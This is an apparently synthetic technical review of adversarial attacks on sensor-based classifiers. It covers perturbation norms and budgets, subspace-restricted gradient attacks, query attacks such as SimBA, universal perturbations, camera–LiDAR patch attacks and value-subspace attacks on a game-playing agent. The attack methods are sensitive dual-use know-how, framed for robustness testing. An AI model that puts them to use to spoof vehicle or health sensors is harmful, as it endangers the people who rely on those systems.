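# Adversarial robustness of sensor-based classifiers: low-dimensional perturbations and spoofing

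## Sensors, classifiers, perturbations and spoofing

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps giving correct labels when somebody deliberately alters its input. Most research concerns photographs, where a change too faint for a person to notice can change the label. But many classifiers use other sensor measurements, such as laser returns around a car, accelerations in a phone, Wi-Fi signals crossing a room, voltages on a scalp or the current a chip draws. Attackers may have reasons to fool these sensor-based classifiers, which recognise activities, detect falls and identify people by their walk.

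An attacker can rarely change a classifier's input at will. Some attackers can change only a few of the measurements, while others cannot edit the data and have to act on the sensor from outside, with sound, light or radio waves. Spoofing means making a sensor report a plausible but false measurement by acting on the physical world or on the sensor hardware. Testers mostly edit recorded data and count how often the label changes, which is easier than spoofing a sensor. A central question in the field is how well these counts predict resistance to spoofing.

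### From a movement to a label

A phone can use its motion sensors to recognise what its owner is doing. *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012), a public dataset in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, contains recordings from 30 volunteers who wore a Samsung Galaxy S II on the waist while walking, climbing and descending stairs, sitting, standing and lying down. The phone's accelerometer measured acceleration along three axes and its gyroscope measured rotation about three axes, both 50 times a second.

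*WALNUT* (Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail a common type of accelerometer, in which acceleration displaces a tiny mass on springs. The size of the acceleration is kd/m, where k is the spring stiffness, d the displacement and m the mass. The displacement changes an electrical capacitance, which a circuit converts into a voltage. The part of a sensor that converts a physical quantity into an electrical signal is called the transducer. Strictly, this transducer measures the position of the mass, which everything downstream treats as acceleration.

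The voltage is weak, so an amplifier enlarges it. Amplifiers have upper and lower limits and flatten whatever exceeds them, which is called clipping. A low-pass filter then removes fast oscillations, and a digitiser (an analogue-to-digital converter) samples the voltage at regular intervals and outputs numbers. The filter has to come before the digitiser because sampling can make fast oscillations indistinguishable from slow ones, an effect called aliasing. For example, at 50 samples a second, a 49 Hz oscillation can produce the same readings as a 1 Hz one.

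In the phone dataset, software filters noise out of the sensor stream and cuts it into windows of 2.56 seconds, or 128 readings per axis, each overlapping the next by half. Another low-pass filter, set at 0.3 Hz, separates gravity from body movement. From each window the software calculates 561 features, numbers that summarise the signal over time and by frequency. A classifier uses these features to assign the window one of six activity labels.

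Other sensors follow the same sequence of steps with different components. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) describes the steps for Wi-Fi sensing. The receiver compares known symbols in each packet with what arrived to measure how much the room weakened and delayed the signal on each frequency and antenna pair. Software cleans and rescales these measurements, and a neural network predicts an activity or an identity from them.

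Neither chain verifies where a signal came from. *Sensor Security* (2022), a survey, traces this weakness to the transducer, which cannot distinguish a legitimate physical input from a fake one. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) points out that cryptographic protocols can protect digital messages but leave the sensor exposed to signal injection, in which an attacker supplies energy that the hardware converts into a false reading.

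### Adversarial examples, norms and budgets

A classifier is a function f that takes a list x of n numbers and returns a label. A perturbation δ is a list of n changes, one for each number in x, and the classifier then receives x′ = x + δ. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) calls x′ an adversarial example if f gives it a wrong label and its distance from x is below some limit.

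They do not require the model to have labelled x correctly before the attack, so ordinary mistakes count as successes for the attacker. A tester who starts only from correctly labelled inputs will usually report a lower attack success rate (the share of test inputs on which an attack achieves its goal) for the same model. The rate is hard to interpret unless the tester states both the denominator and the attacker's goal. An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular label (a targeted attack), which is harder to achieve.

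Three rules for measuring distance are in common use. Suppose a perturbation changes three readings by 2, −3 and 6.

- The ℓ1 norm adds the sizes of the changes: 2 + 3 + 6 = 11.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 6.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation that a test allows. With ε = 6.5, the example above is within the budget under ℓ∞ but exceeds it under the other two norms, so a budget must be stated with its norm. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines a threat model as a way of measuring perturbations and a threshold, which together determine what the attacker may do.

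The gap between the norms widens as the number of inputs grows. Changing each of 500 readings by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ2 norm of about 2.24 and an ℓ1 norm of 50.

For images, ε is usually chosen so that a human viewer would miss the perturbation. That reasoning transfers badly to sensors, since nobody looks at an accelerometer window. A sensor budget has to be based on something else, such as the power of a transmitter or the sensitivity of an automatic check. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes choose the ℓ2 norm because its square corresponds to signal energy, and they set ε relative to each signal as ε = ‖x‖₂ · 10^(−SNR/20), where SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. The perturbation's ℓ2 norm can be up to a tenth of the signal's at 20 dB and a hundredth at 40 dB, so a higher SNR means a weaker attacker.

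Accelerations and rotation rates have different units, so they cannot meaningfully be added until software rescales them. After rescaling, the same ε corresponds to a different physical disturbance on each channel.

### Dimension, subspaces and the 50-of-500 question

The input dimension, n, is the number of values the classifier takes. It depends on how the sensor data is processed before it reaches the classifier. The phone classifier has 561 dimensions if it takes features, but would have 768 if it took the raw windows, which hold 128 readings on each of six axes. One of the Wi-Fi formats that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes use has 3 × 114 × 250 = 85,500 values.

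A subspace is the set of input changes that an attacker can make by combining a fixed list of directions, and its dimension is the number of independent directions in the list. An attacker who can set 50 of the inputs freely, but can't change the others, has a 50-dimensional subspace. A single direction can also change many inputs at once. An attacker who can only add the same constant to all 128 readings on one axis has a one-dimensional subspace, even though all 128 numbers change. If the attacker can instead add an oscillation of fixed frequency and choose its strength and timing, the subspace has two dimensions, because every such oscillation is a combination of a sine and a cosine at that frequency.

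Godfrey and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States consider a model that takes 500 inputs, of which an attacker is likely to reach only 50, perhaps because the system combines several sensors and one is easier to access. They ask how much safer the model is than if the attacker could reach all 500, and how that compares with restricting the attacker to a fixed subspace of 100 dimensions, or of 5. An engineer assessing an unfamiliar sensor, with no published attacks to consult, would like to answer these questions from numbers that are easy to obtain, such as dimension.

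Limiting an attacker to a tenth of the input dimensions might reduce the danger to roughly a tenth. It might also reduce it much less, because the attacker needs only one direction that changes the classifier's output, and 50 dimensions contain a great many directions.

The norm used to bound the perturbation also matters. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, an attacker with 50 inputs can build a perturbation of Euclidean length at most 0.71, while an attacker with all 500 can reach 2.24. Under an ℓ2 budget, both can use the same length, but the attacker with 50 inputs concentrates it on fewer inputs. Godfrey and colleagues found that attack success drops sharply only when the attacker controls less than about a tenth of the input dimensions, though they chose subspaces at random and worked with images. A real attacker who has captured one sensor controls a particular set of 50 inputs, and the classifier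 may depend on those heavily or hardly at all.

### What the attacker can reach and what the attacker knows

According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that sense and act, a useful threat model specifies the attacker's objectives, the interfaces the attacker can reach, the permitted modifications and the intended effects. Of these, the interface matters most for sensor-based classifiers.

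An attacker who edits recorded data has what the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls "testing data control", the ability to add perturbations to the samples that a deployed model receives. Tampered hardware, or malware on the device that runs the classifier, could provide this control. This attacker can set any input to any value, so the limit ε on the size of the perturbation is one that the tester imposes.

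An attacker who controls only some channels has the same power over those channels, but the perturbation is exactly zero on the rest. This case arises naturally in systems that combine sensors, so *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers attacks on the camera and the radar separately.

Some attackers can act only on the physical world. Trippel and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who cannot access the digitised readings or touch the sensor, but can play sound near it at frequencies between 2 and 30 kHz. Any signal this attacker produces must pass through the transducer, amplifier, filter, digitiser and software before it reaches the classifier. The reachable set is the set of all inputs that an attacker with given physical means can make the classifier receive.

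A reachable set is seldom a subspace. A laser can add light to a detector but cannot remove it, and amplifiers clip. Some radio attacks multiply the signal by a factor α, whereas a digital attack would add to it. As Gopalakrishnan and Hailes note, the result can still be written as an added perturbation, δ = (α − 1)x, but its direction then depends on the input. Physical attackers also tend to reach only some channels, so an attacker may be limited both in which channels they can change and in how they can change them.

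Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system, which is separate from what they can reach. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. Evaluators assume this to test the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but can often submit inputs and observe the outputs, as confidence scores or bare labels. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and hope that the same perturbation works on the target. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the trained parameters.

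An attacker may know about the sensor, the classifier or both, and the literature uses the same terms for both kinds of knowledge. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of sensor hardware vulnerabilities, calls an attack white-box if the attacker needs details of the sensor, such as the frequencies to which it is sensitive, even if the attacker knows nothing about the classifier. Attackers can often learn these details by buying the same sensor, and Trippel and colleagues assume an attacker with ample time to study an identical device. Conversely, an attacker who knows every parameter of a neural network may have no equipment except a loudspeaker.

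### Why a low attack success rate is not resistance to spoofing

A digital test edits recorded data directly, whereas in a physical trial a real sensor measures the attacker's signal or object. If a digital test finds an attack success rate of 2 per cent at a perturbation budget ε, then for 98 per cent of the test inputs, one search procedure found no perturbation within that budget that achieved the attack's goal. This does not establish resistance to spoofing, which depends on the reachable set, meaning all the sensor readings an attacker can physically produce. That set may extend far beyond the budget.

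If an attacker makes the accelerometer of a phone lying on a table report the rhythm of a person walking, the classifier returns "walking", which is the right answer for that input. The false window of readings is far from the true one, so tests with small perturbation budgets don't cover it, and a classifier with perfect robustness to small perturbations would return the same label. Xiao and colleagues describe spoofed measurements as "seemingly legitimate but erroneous". The more convincing the forgery, the less the outcome depends on the classifier's decision boundary.

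Physical attacks that exploit a classifier's decision boundary also often exceed the perturbation limits used for digital attacks. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) explains that physical attacks on traffic signs typically need much larger perturbations because the change must still work despite the effects of the camera, viewing angle and lighting.

Conversely, many perturbations that succeed on recorded data are out of a physical attacker's reach. At 50 readings a second, a perturbation that pushes alternate readings up and down is a 25 Hz oscillation, the frequency at which the filter before the digitiser should start cutting. The review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025) identifies two conversions that a physical attack must survive, first from the computed perturbation to a real object or signal, and then back to data through the sensor. A high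 success rate for digital attacks can therefore overstate the danger.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes test digitally because a Wi-Fi receiver adjusts its own gain and timing in ways that defeat the usual gradient calculations. They perturb the data after the receiver has extracted it and regard the result as an upper bound on what an attacker could do over the air. This bound is reasonable for an attacker who keeps within the same ε, provided the search comes close to the worst perturbation, but it does not apply to a spoofer with a stronger transmitter. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that, for machines that act on what they sense, simulation, tests with real hardware in the loop and physical trials should remain separate kinds of evidence, and that surviving random corruption is no evidence of surviving an adversary who adapts.

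## How perturbations confined to a subspace are built

An attacker confined to a subspace must choose a set of directions and how far to move the input along each. Finding the distances is a routine optimisation problem that one algorithm can solve for almost any set of directions. The choice of directions matters more. Some methods choose them without any knowledge of the signals or the model, some use general knowledge about signals, and some need full access to the model.

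### Projected gradient descent in subspace coordinates

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box attack. It moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the classifier's error fastest, brings the perturbation back within the budget if necessary, and repeats. Godfrey and colleagues adapt it to a subspace by writing the perturbation as Uδ. The matrix U has n rows, one for each coordinate of the input x, and d columns, one for each dimension of the subspace. The columns are perpendicular and have length 1. The attacker chooses only the d numbers in δ, and the classifier receives x + Uδ.

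The search starts from δ = 0 and repeats these steps T times:

1. Calculate the gradient, meaning how fast the classifier's loss changes with each entry of δ. (The loss is a number that grows as the correct label becomes less likely.) This gradient equals Uᵀ times the ordinary gradient with respect to the inputs, so whatever lies outside the subspace drops out.
2. Normalise the gradient. Under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget, divide it by its norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget, keep only the sign of each entry.
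3. Add η times the normalised gradient to δ, where η is the step size.
4. If the norm of δ now exceeds ε, shrink δ until its norm equals ε.
5. Replace any value of x + Uδ that the sensor could not report with the nearest valid value, subtract x, and multiply by Uᵀ to get back to d coordinates.

Step 4 measures the length of δ, but the budget is meant to limit the length of Uδ. Under the ℓ2 norm, the two lengths are always equal. Under the ℓ∞ norm, they are equal if each column of U selects a single input. If a column spreads over many inputs, the lengths differ, and the tester has to measure Uδ itself.

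### A worked example with two directions

Suppose a classifier takes four accelerometer readings and calculates the score 4x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄ + b, where b is a constant. It returns "walking" if the score is positive and "standing" otherwise. One recorded window scores 4. The attacker can add any combination of u₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), which shifts all four readings equally, and u₂ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1), which raises the first two and lowers the last two. The perturbation's ℓ2 norm can be at most ε = 1.

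One unit of u₁ raises the score by ½(4 + 3 + 1 − 2) = 3, and one unit of u₂ raises it by ½(4 + 3 − 1 + 2) = 4. In subspace coordinates the gradient of the score is therefore (3, 4), which has length 5. The attacker wants to lower the score, so they step against the gradient. A single step of size 1 uses the whole budget and gives δ = (−0.6, −0.8). The score falls by 5, to −1, and the label changes to "standing". The readings change by Uδ = (−0.7, −0.7, 0.1, 0.1).

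The smallest perturbation in this subspace that reaches the decision boundary has length 4/5 = 0.8. An attacker who could change all four readings independently would need a perturbation of length 4/√30, or about 0.73. Restricting the attacker to this two-dimensional subspace increases the required length only slightly, because most of the classifier's gradient happens to lie in the span of u₁ and u₂.

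Clipping can move a perturbation out of the subspace, and projecting it back can push a reading out of range again. Suppose the sensor cannot report anything below −2 and the first reading is −1.4. The attack would push it to −2.1, so step 5 cuts the change from −0.7 to −0.6. Multiplying by Uᵀ then gives δ = (−0.55, −0.75), which changes the first reading by −0.65 and leaves it at −2.05, still out of range. The attacker can clip once more and accept a perturbation slightly outside the subspace. Here the score ends at −0.45, so the attack still works.

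### Steps that are too small

When the same attack uses four steps of size 0.1, δ reaches a length of only 0.4. This is true even though every step points the same way, because the gradient of a linear score is constant. The score falls from 4 to 2 and the label stays "walking". A tester who recorded "no success at ε = 1" would be wrong, since the search included no perturbation longer than 0.4.

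Godfrey and colleagues ran into this problem with some standard step sizes. Their attacks stopped well short of the nominal budget, which made the models look more robust than they were. To correct it, they treat the search as a random walk. If T steps of length η pointed in independent random directions, they would typically carry δ a distance of η√T. Setting that equal to ε gives η = ε/√T, which they double for safety:

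- under ℓ2, η = 2ε/√T;
- under ℓ∞, η = 2ε/(√T · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/d)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The ℓ∞ rule has an extra factor because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest entry of δ. After many random steps of ±η, each entry behaves like η√T times a standard normal variable, and the largest of d standard normal variables is near Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/d). With 16 steps, the ℓ2 rule gives a step size of ε/2 for any d, while the ℓ∞ rule gives about 0.24ε for 50 dimensions and 0.17ε for 500. The ℓ∞ rule fails for very small subspaces, since Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/d) is zero when d = 2.

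Godfrey and colleagues admit that the random-walk assumption is almost certainly false, because successive gradients are related, but it is still useful for comparing subspaces. Their reasoning implies that a single fixed step size under ℓ∞ would fall furthest short of the budget in the smallest subspaces, and would exaggerate how much restricting the attacker protects the classifier. A simple precaution is to report the norm the perturbations reached alongside the nominal ε.

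### Random coordinates and random directions

The simplest subspace consists of d inputs picked at random, so each column of U contains a single 1. Picking them requires no knowledge of the model and no queries. Running PGD in this subspace requires the model's gradients, but an attacker who sees only confidence scores can search for a perturbation of the same inputs by trial and error.

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced SimBA, which builds a perturbation from a list of perpendicular unit directions. It picks a direction at random, adds a fixed amount of it to the input, and queries the model for its confidence in the correct label. If the confidence falls, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise it tries subtracting the same amount, and abandons the direction if that fails too. It never uses a direction twice. Each update takes 1.4 to 1.5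 queries on average, and after T updates of size s the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of at most s√T. With the paper's step size of 0.2, 400 successful updates give a norm of 4.

In a test on 1,000 photographs that the image classifier ResNet-50 had labelled correctly, SimBA changed one colour value of one pixel at a time. It changed the label of 98.6 per cent of the photographs, with an average of 1,665 queries and an average perturbation ℓ2 norm of 3.98. For a sensor, the equivalent would be to change one reading on one axis at a time. But SimBA needs confidence scores, and a device such as a fall detector may only output an alarm or no alarm.

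A random subspace can also be rotated, so that each direction changes every input a little. To build one, an attacker can fill a matrix with random numbers and make its columns perpendicular. Guo, Gardner and colleagues avoided this method for large photographs because storing the directions takes too much memory, but 50 directions for a 500-input sensor need only 25,000 numbers.

Perturbing an input along a single random direction is a weak attack. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) added random vectors with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 to photographs with an average norm of about 50,000. The image classifier CaffeNet changed its label for only 10 per cent of the photographs.

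### Low frequencies

Choosing directions blindly wastes effort on ones that hardly affect the classifier. An attacker who knows nothing about the model may still know that most of the content of natural images and many other signals lies in slow variations. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a signal as a sum of cosine waves. For a window of N readings, direction j has the value cos(π(i + ½)j/N) at reading i, apart from a scaling factor. Keeping only the directions with small j gives a low-frequency subspace.

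For the phone accelerometer, with windows of 128 readings at 50 a second, direction j oscillates at about 0.2j Hz. The first 16 directions therefore cover everything from a constant offset to 2.9 Hz, which includes the rhythm of ordinary walking. The filter in front of a digitiser also lets these slow changes through.

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) applied this idea to photographs with 150,528 input values. The only extra work in a white-box attack is to take the DCT of the gradient and drop the high-frequency part. Keeping an eighth of the frequencies along each side of the image left 2,352 dimensions, and the attack still succeeded on every image. The mean squared change was about two and a half times as large as without the restriction. The success rate fell to 95.5 per cent with 588 dimensions and 56 per cent with 147.

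Restricting perturbations to low frequencies helps most when the attacker cannot see gradients. The boundary attack, for example, needs only the model's predicted label. It starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and moves towards the original input in small random steps, keeping each step only if the label is still wrong. Guo, Frank and Weinberger drew these steps from the low-frequency subspace, where more of them succeed. This cut the median number of queries needed to find an imperceptible perturbation by a factor of four, to about 1,000.

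SimBA gains less from low frequencies. Guo, Gardner and colleagues found that 98 per cent of random low-frequency directions lowered the model's confidence when either added or subtracted, compared with 73 per cent of single pixel values. Using low frequencies reduced the average number of queries from 1,665 to 1,283, but the success rate fell from 98.6 to 97.8 per cent because the search found no low-frequency adversarial example for a few images. On CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, the low-frequency version needed 353 queries on average, compared with 322 for the pixel version. A raw window from the phone has only 768 values, so low frequencies may save few queries there.

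*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) concludes that low-frequency attacks are not more effective in general. If an unrestricted white-box attack already succeeds consistently, restricting it can only make it weaker. The advantages of restricting an attack to low frequencies are a shorter search and better results against models whose defences protect those frequencies poorly. Having fewer dimensions cannot fully explain the benefit, because Guo, Frank and Weinberger point out that restricting an attack to high frequencies does not help in the same way.

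Later query attacks kept the low-frequency subspace and improved how they used it. *QEBA* (2020), a label-only attack, draws its trial perturbations from the lowest frequencies. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does the same but uses confidence scores. It adds low-frequency noise samples to the input, records how much each one changes the scores, and uses those changes to estimate a gradient.

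### Singular vectors and universal perturbations

An attacker with access to a model's gradients can look for directions that work on many inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated, for each of many photographs, the smallest perturbation that reached the decision boundary. Such a perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where they meet. They scaled each perturbation to length 1, made them the columns of a matrix, and calculated its singular vectors. The first singular vector is the direction that the columns share most strongly, and each later one is the most strongly shared direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Each vector's singular value measures how much of the columns it accounts for.

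The singular values fell quickly, so a few directions captured most of the variation. They would have fallen slowly if the boundaries near different photographs were unrelated to each other. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then drew a random vector from the subspace of the first 100 singular vectors, again with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, and added it to photographs they had not used to build the subspace. CaffeNet changed its label for nearly 38 per cent of these, compared with 10 per cent for a random vector from the whole input space.

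They did better still by searching for a universal perturbation, a single direction that changes the labels of many images. The algorithm starts with a perturbation v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. Whenever v fails to change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest addition to v that would change it, adds it, and shrinks v back to the size limit if necessary. It repeats the pass until v changes enough labels.

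The resulting perturbation, with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, changed CaffeNet's label for about 85 per cent of 50,000 validation photographs. With the ℓ∞ norm limited to 10, on a pixel scale that runs to 255, the rates for six networks ranged from 77.8 to 93.7 per cent. These fooling rates count every changed label, including labels that were originally wrong.

Building a universal perturbation takes many gradient calculations, but applying it takes no queries. The attacker doesn't need to know the current input, which would suit someone who can act on a sensor but cannot see its readings. With windowed signals, though, the attacker would have to align the perturbation with the start of each window. The attacker may not need the target's own gradients either, since a perturbation built on the network VGG-19 fooled each of the five other networks on at least 53 per cent of images.

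Building a universal perturbation usually takes a lot of data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 images for their main results, and with 500 they fooled one network on just over 30 per cent of new images. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, needed only 64 images to fool a network on more than 60 per cent of a set of 50,000. They used the Jacobian J of a hidden layer, the matrix of rates at which each of the layer's outputs changes with each input. They looked for the vector v with an ℓp norm of 1 that makes the ℓq norm of Jv largest. As *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) notes, they found it with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the matrix and its transpose and rescales the result.

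Defending against one universal direction does not remove the others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built five universal perturbations for the same network by shuffling the training images, and these were nearly perpendicular to each other. They also retrained another network, VGG-F, on images that contained universal perturbations. New perturbations built for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2 per cent, down from 93.7 before retraining, and the rate was 80 per cent after a second round.

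### All the channels of one sensor

Sometimes the attacker's access determines the subspace. For example, a system may combine a camera with a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. If the attacker can alter only the camera data, U has one column for each camera value and zeros in every LiDAR row. Combining sensors is supposed to protect against this attacker, because the LiDAR data can conflict with the false camera data.

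Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, tested that assumption by altering only the camera images fed to six models that detect objects from combined camera and LiDAR data. The camera seems to be the less important sensor, since LiDAR-only models detect objects much more accurately than camera-only models.

The researchers first used the models' gradients to find which parts of the image mattered. They placed an adjustable mask over the whole image, with values from 0 (keep the original pixel) to 1 (replace it with an adversarial one). Over thousands of rounds, they adjusted the mask and the replacement pixels to lower the models' detection scores while keeping the mask as small as possible. Mask values stayed high only where changes lowered the scores most. For some models those places were the objects, while for others they covered the whole scene, including the road.

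Cheng and colleagues then designed patches to suit each model. For the two models that were sensitive everywhere, a patch on the background hid nearby objects. It cut mean average precision (a 0-to-1 measure of detection accuracy) from 0.824 to 0.353. A patch attached to a particular object worked on all the models and cut that object's average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. This white-box method requires no queries, but it doesn't limit the attacker to small changes, since the pixels inside the patch can be any valid colour.

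The same patch can fail on one model and succeed on another with the same sensors. In one test, a patch on the road did not affect DeepInteraction but stopped BEVFusion-PKU from detecting the objects around the patch. The attacker controlled the same channels in both cases, so the dimension was also the same.

Attacks through the LiDAR alone can also defeat fusion. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2022 attack by Hallyburton and colleagues that added false LiDAR points. It compromised all eight perception algorithms they tested, some of which used only LiDAR while others used both LiDAR and cameras. The attackers needed no access to the models' internals. However, Cheng and colleagues point out that such attacks require equipment such as photodiodes and laser diodes, whereas a camera patch can be printed.

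*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* evaluates five fusion models on recorded driving data, with eight kinds of camera perturbation and three kinds of radar perturbation. Moderate camera perturbations severely degraded both object detection and distance estimation, while radar perturbations had smaller effects, especially on object detection. The paper attributes the difference to the models' heavy reliance on detailed camera features, and to processing that filters radar points and gives less weight to those that look unreliable.

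These perturbations were fixed distortions, such as blur, made without gradients or feedback from the models. The camera results therefore show that crude attacks can succeed. The radar results are weaker evidence because nobody searched the radar's subspace for the most damaging direction. A model may also withstand radar attacks simply because it makes little use of radar data.

### Subspaces learned from another model

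An attacker without access to the target's gradients can learn useful directions from a different model. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) begins with a theoretical argument that perturbations occupy few dimensions. A network is almost linear close to a given input, so the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label lies in a subspace with at most as many dimensions as there are labels. For the phone classifier, which distinguishes six activities, that would be at most six dimensions.

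This argument applies to one input at a time. Different inputs can have different six-dimensional subspaces, so the argument does not by itself show that an attacker can use one small set of directions for every input. Liu and colleagues also decomposed individual perturbations, treating each as a grid of pixels, and found that a fifth of the singular values reproduced them well. That test measures how simple the pattern in one image is, not whether perturbations for different images share directions.

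The better evidence for shared directions is that the attack by Liu and colleagues works. The attacker needs a public model and some images, neither of which has to match the target. In most of the tests, they calculated the gradients of a network called DenseNet-121 on about 9,000 images. To suppress noise, they multiplied each gradient by a map of the pixels that mattered most to the network's decision. They then trained an autoencoder, which consists of one network that compresses an input to a short code and another that reconstructs the input from the code. During the attack, they fed random codes to the second network and used its outputs as directions for existing query attacks. These directions do not strictly form a subspace, because an autoencoder is not linear, but they serve the same purpose.

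Their most striking result came from testing a modified version of HopSkipJump, an existing label-only attack, on a bird classifier. Across 100 correctly labelled images, the median ℓ2 norm of the smallest successful perturbation fell from 2.64 to 0.82. With the norm limited to 2, the share of images on which the attack fooled the classifier rose from 34 to 80 per cent. The original attack took about 10,000 queries to reach 34 per cent, and the modified version took fewer than 1,000. For a car classifier, the median norm fell only from 2.94 to 2.51.

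The directions could be learned from images very different from the target's. Against a bird classifier trained from scratch, directions learned from photographs of faces reduced the median from 1.81 to about 0.76, and directions learned from a broad collection of objects reduced it to about 0.6. Liu and colleagues also replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a linear method based on singular vectors, but it did no better than the original attack. They kept 9,024 components from 9,000 images, which hardly narrows the search, so a much smaller linear subspace might do better.

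The attacks in this work all target images. Applying the method to a sensor would require a public model and recordings of a similar kind, which exist for activity recognition but may not exist for an unusual industrial sensor.

### Subspaces drawn from an agent's value estimates

Sensors usually deliver a continuous stream, and a system that remembers past readings can average out a brief disturbance. *Critic-Induced Value-Subspace Attacks* (CIVA; Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks such a system, DreamerV3, an agent that plays games and controls simulated bodies from images. DreamerV3 keeps an internal summary of past observations, and a component called the critic estimates future reward.

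The attacker lets the agent run and collects 600 frames. For each frame, the attacker uses eight steps of ordinary PGD to search all 12,288 pixel values for a perturbation that lowers the critic's estimate. The attacker then stacks the 600 perturbations into a matrix, calculates its singular vectors and keeps the first 32, which account for more than 95 per cent of the perturbations' total squared size. A simple rule is to keep enough directions to reach 95 per cent, which meant between 28 and 40 directions on the three tasks in the study.

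During the attack, PGD adjusts only the 32 coefficients, again for eight steps per frame. The attacker then averages the new coefficients with the previous frame's, weighting them 25% and 75%, so that the perturbation changes smoothly. The ℓ∞ budget is 24 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

Wang and colleagues measured how much reward the agent lost, averaged over five runs. On a task in which a simulated body has to walk, the results were:

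| Directions available to the attacker | Loss of reward |
|---|---|
| 32 from the critic's gradients | 26.07% |
| 32 random | 6.90% |
| 32 from the gradients of predicted immediate reward | 4.84% |
| All 12,288 pixel values, without smoothing | 12.61% |

The comparison with random directions holds the dimension fixed, so the difference comes from the choice of directions. Directions chosen to lower the predicted immediate reward did no better than random ones, so access to the model's gradients is not enough if the attacker uses them to optimize the wrong quantity.

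The bottom row needs careful interpretation because the 32 directions lie inside the full pixel space, so an attacker with all the pixels could have used exactly the same perturbations. The full-pixel attack did worse because its search, limited to eight steps on each frame separately, did not find them. Smoothing does not explain the gap, since CIVA without smoothing reached 26.84 per cent. A tester who relied on the full-pixel attack would have overestimated the agent's robustness, as would one who used steps that were too small.

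On the video game Pong, CIVA reduced the average score from 21 to 3. It did not always outperform simpler methods by much. A universal perturbation, fixed for the whole run, reduced the walking agent's reward by 23.25 per cent. It matched CIVA exactly on a third task, the survival game Crafter, but did much worse on Pong. CIVA also requires more knowledge than any query attack. The attacker needs the critic's gradients and an undisturbed run of the agent beforehand, and may have to recompute the directions if the agent's surroundings change substantially.

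## How attack success depends on the dimension and direction of the subspace

Dimension is a useful guide to attack success when the attacker's directions are random, although dimension alone did not determine the damage to the game-playing agent DreamerV3. For random directions, a short calculation on a linear classifier predicts how attack success changes with dimension.

### The margin within a subspace

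A linear classifier with two labels computes a score wᵀx + b, where w is a vector of n weights and b is a constant. The sign of the score determines the label. An attacker who adds Uδ to the input x changes the score by wᵀUδ. To reach the decision boundary, this change must cancel the score, so |wᵀUδ| must equal |wᵀx + b|.

Hölder's inequality limits what a perturbation of a given size can do. It states that |wᵀUδ| is at most ‖wᵀU‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some δ always reaches this limit. The margin within the subspace, meaning the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary, is therefore

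|wᵀx + b| / ‖wᵀU‖_q.

Godfrey and colleagues prove the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. An ℓ2 budget (p = 2) gives q = 2, an ℓ∞ budget gives q = 1, and an ℓ1 budget gives q = ∞. As in the subspace version of PGD, δ and Uδ can differ in size under norms other than ℓ2.

The four-reading classifier used earlier has weights 4, 3, 1 and −2, and the recorded window scores 4. Under the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker who can change all four readings needs a perturbation of 4/(4 + 3 + 1 + 2) = 0.4. An attacker who can change only the first two needs 4/7, or about 0.57, and one who can change only the last two needs 4/3, or about 1.33.

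### The scaling rule

Suppose the attacker gets d of the n inputs, picked at random. Each input has a d/n chance of being among them, so on average the attacker's inputs account for d/n of the total Σ|wᵢ|^q. In the example, under ℓ∞, the weights of the six possible pairs of readings add up to 7, 5, 6, 4, 5 and 3. These sums average 5, exactly half of the total of 10. Taking the q-th root gives

‖wᵀU‖_q ≈ (d/n)^(1/q) · ‖w‖_q.

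An attack with budget ε can succeed when ε‖wᵀU‖_q is at least |wᵀx + b|. Since the weights and the data are the same for every attacker, the success rate depends on the budget and the dimension only through ε(d/n)^(1/q), where d = dim V is the dimension of the subspace V and n = dim X is the dimension of the input space X.

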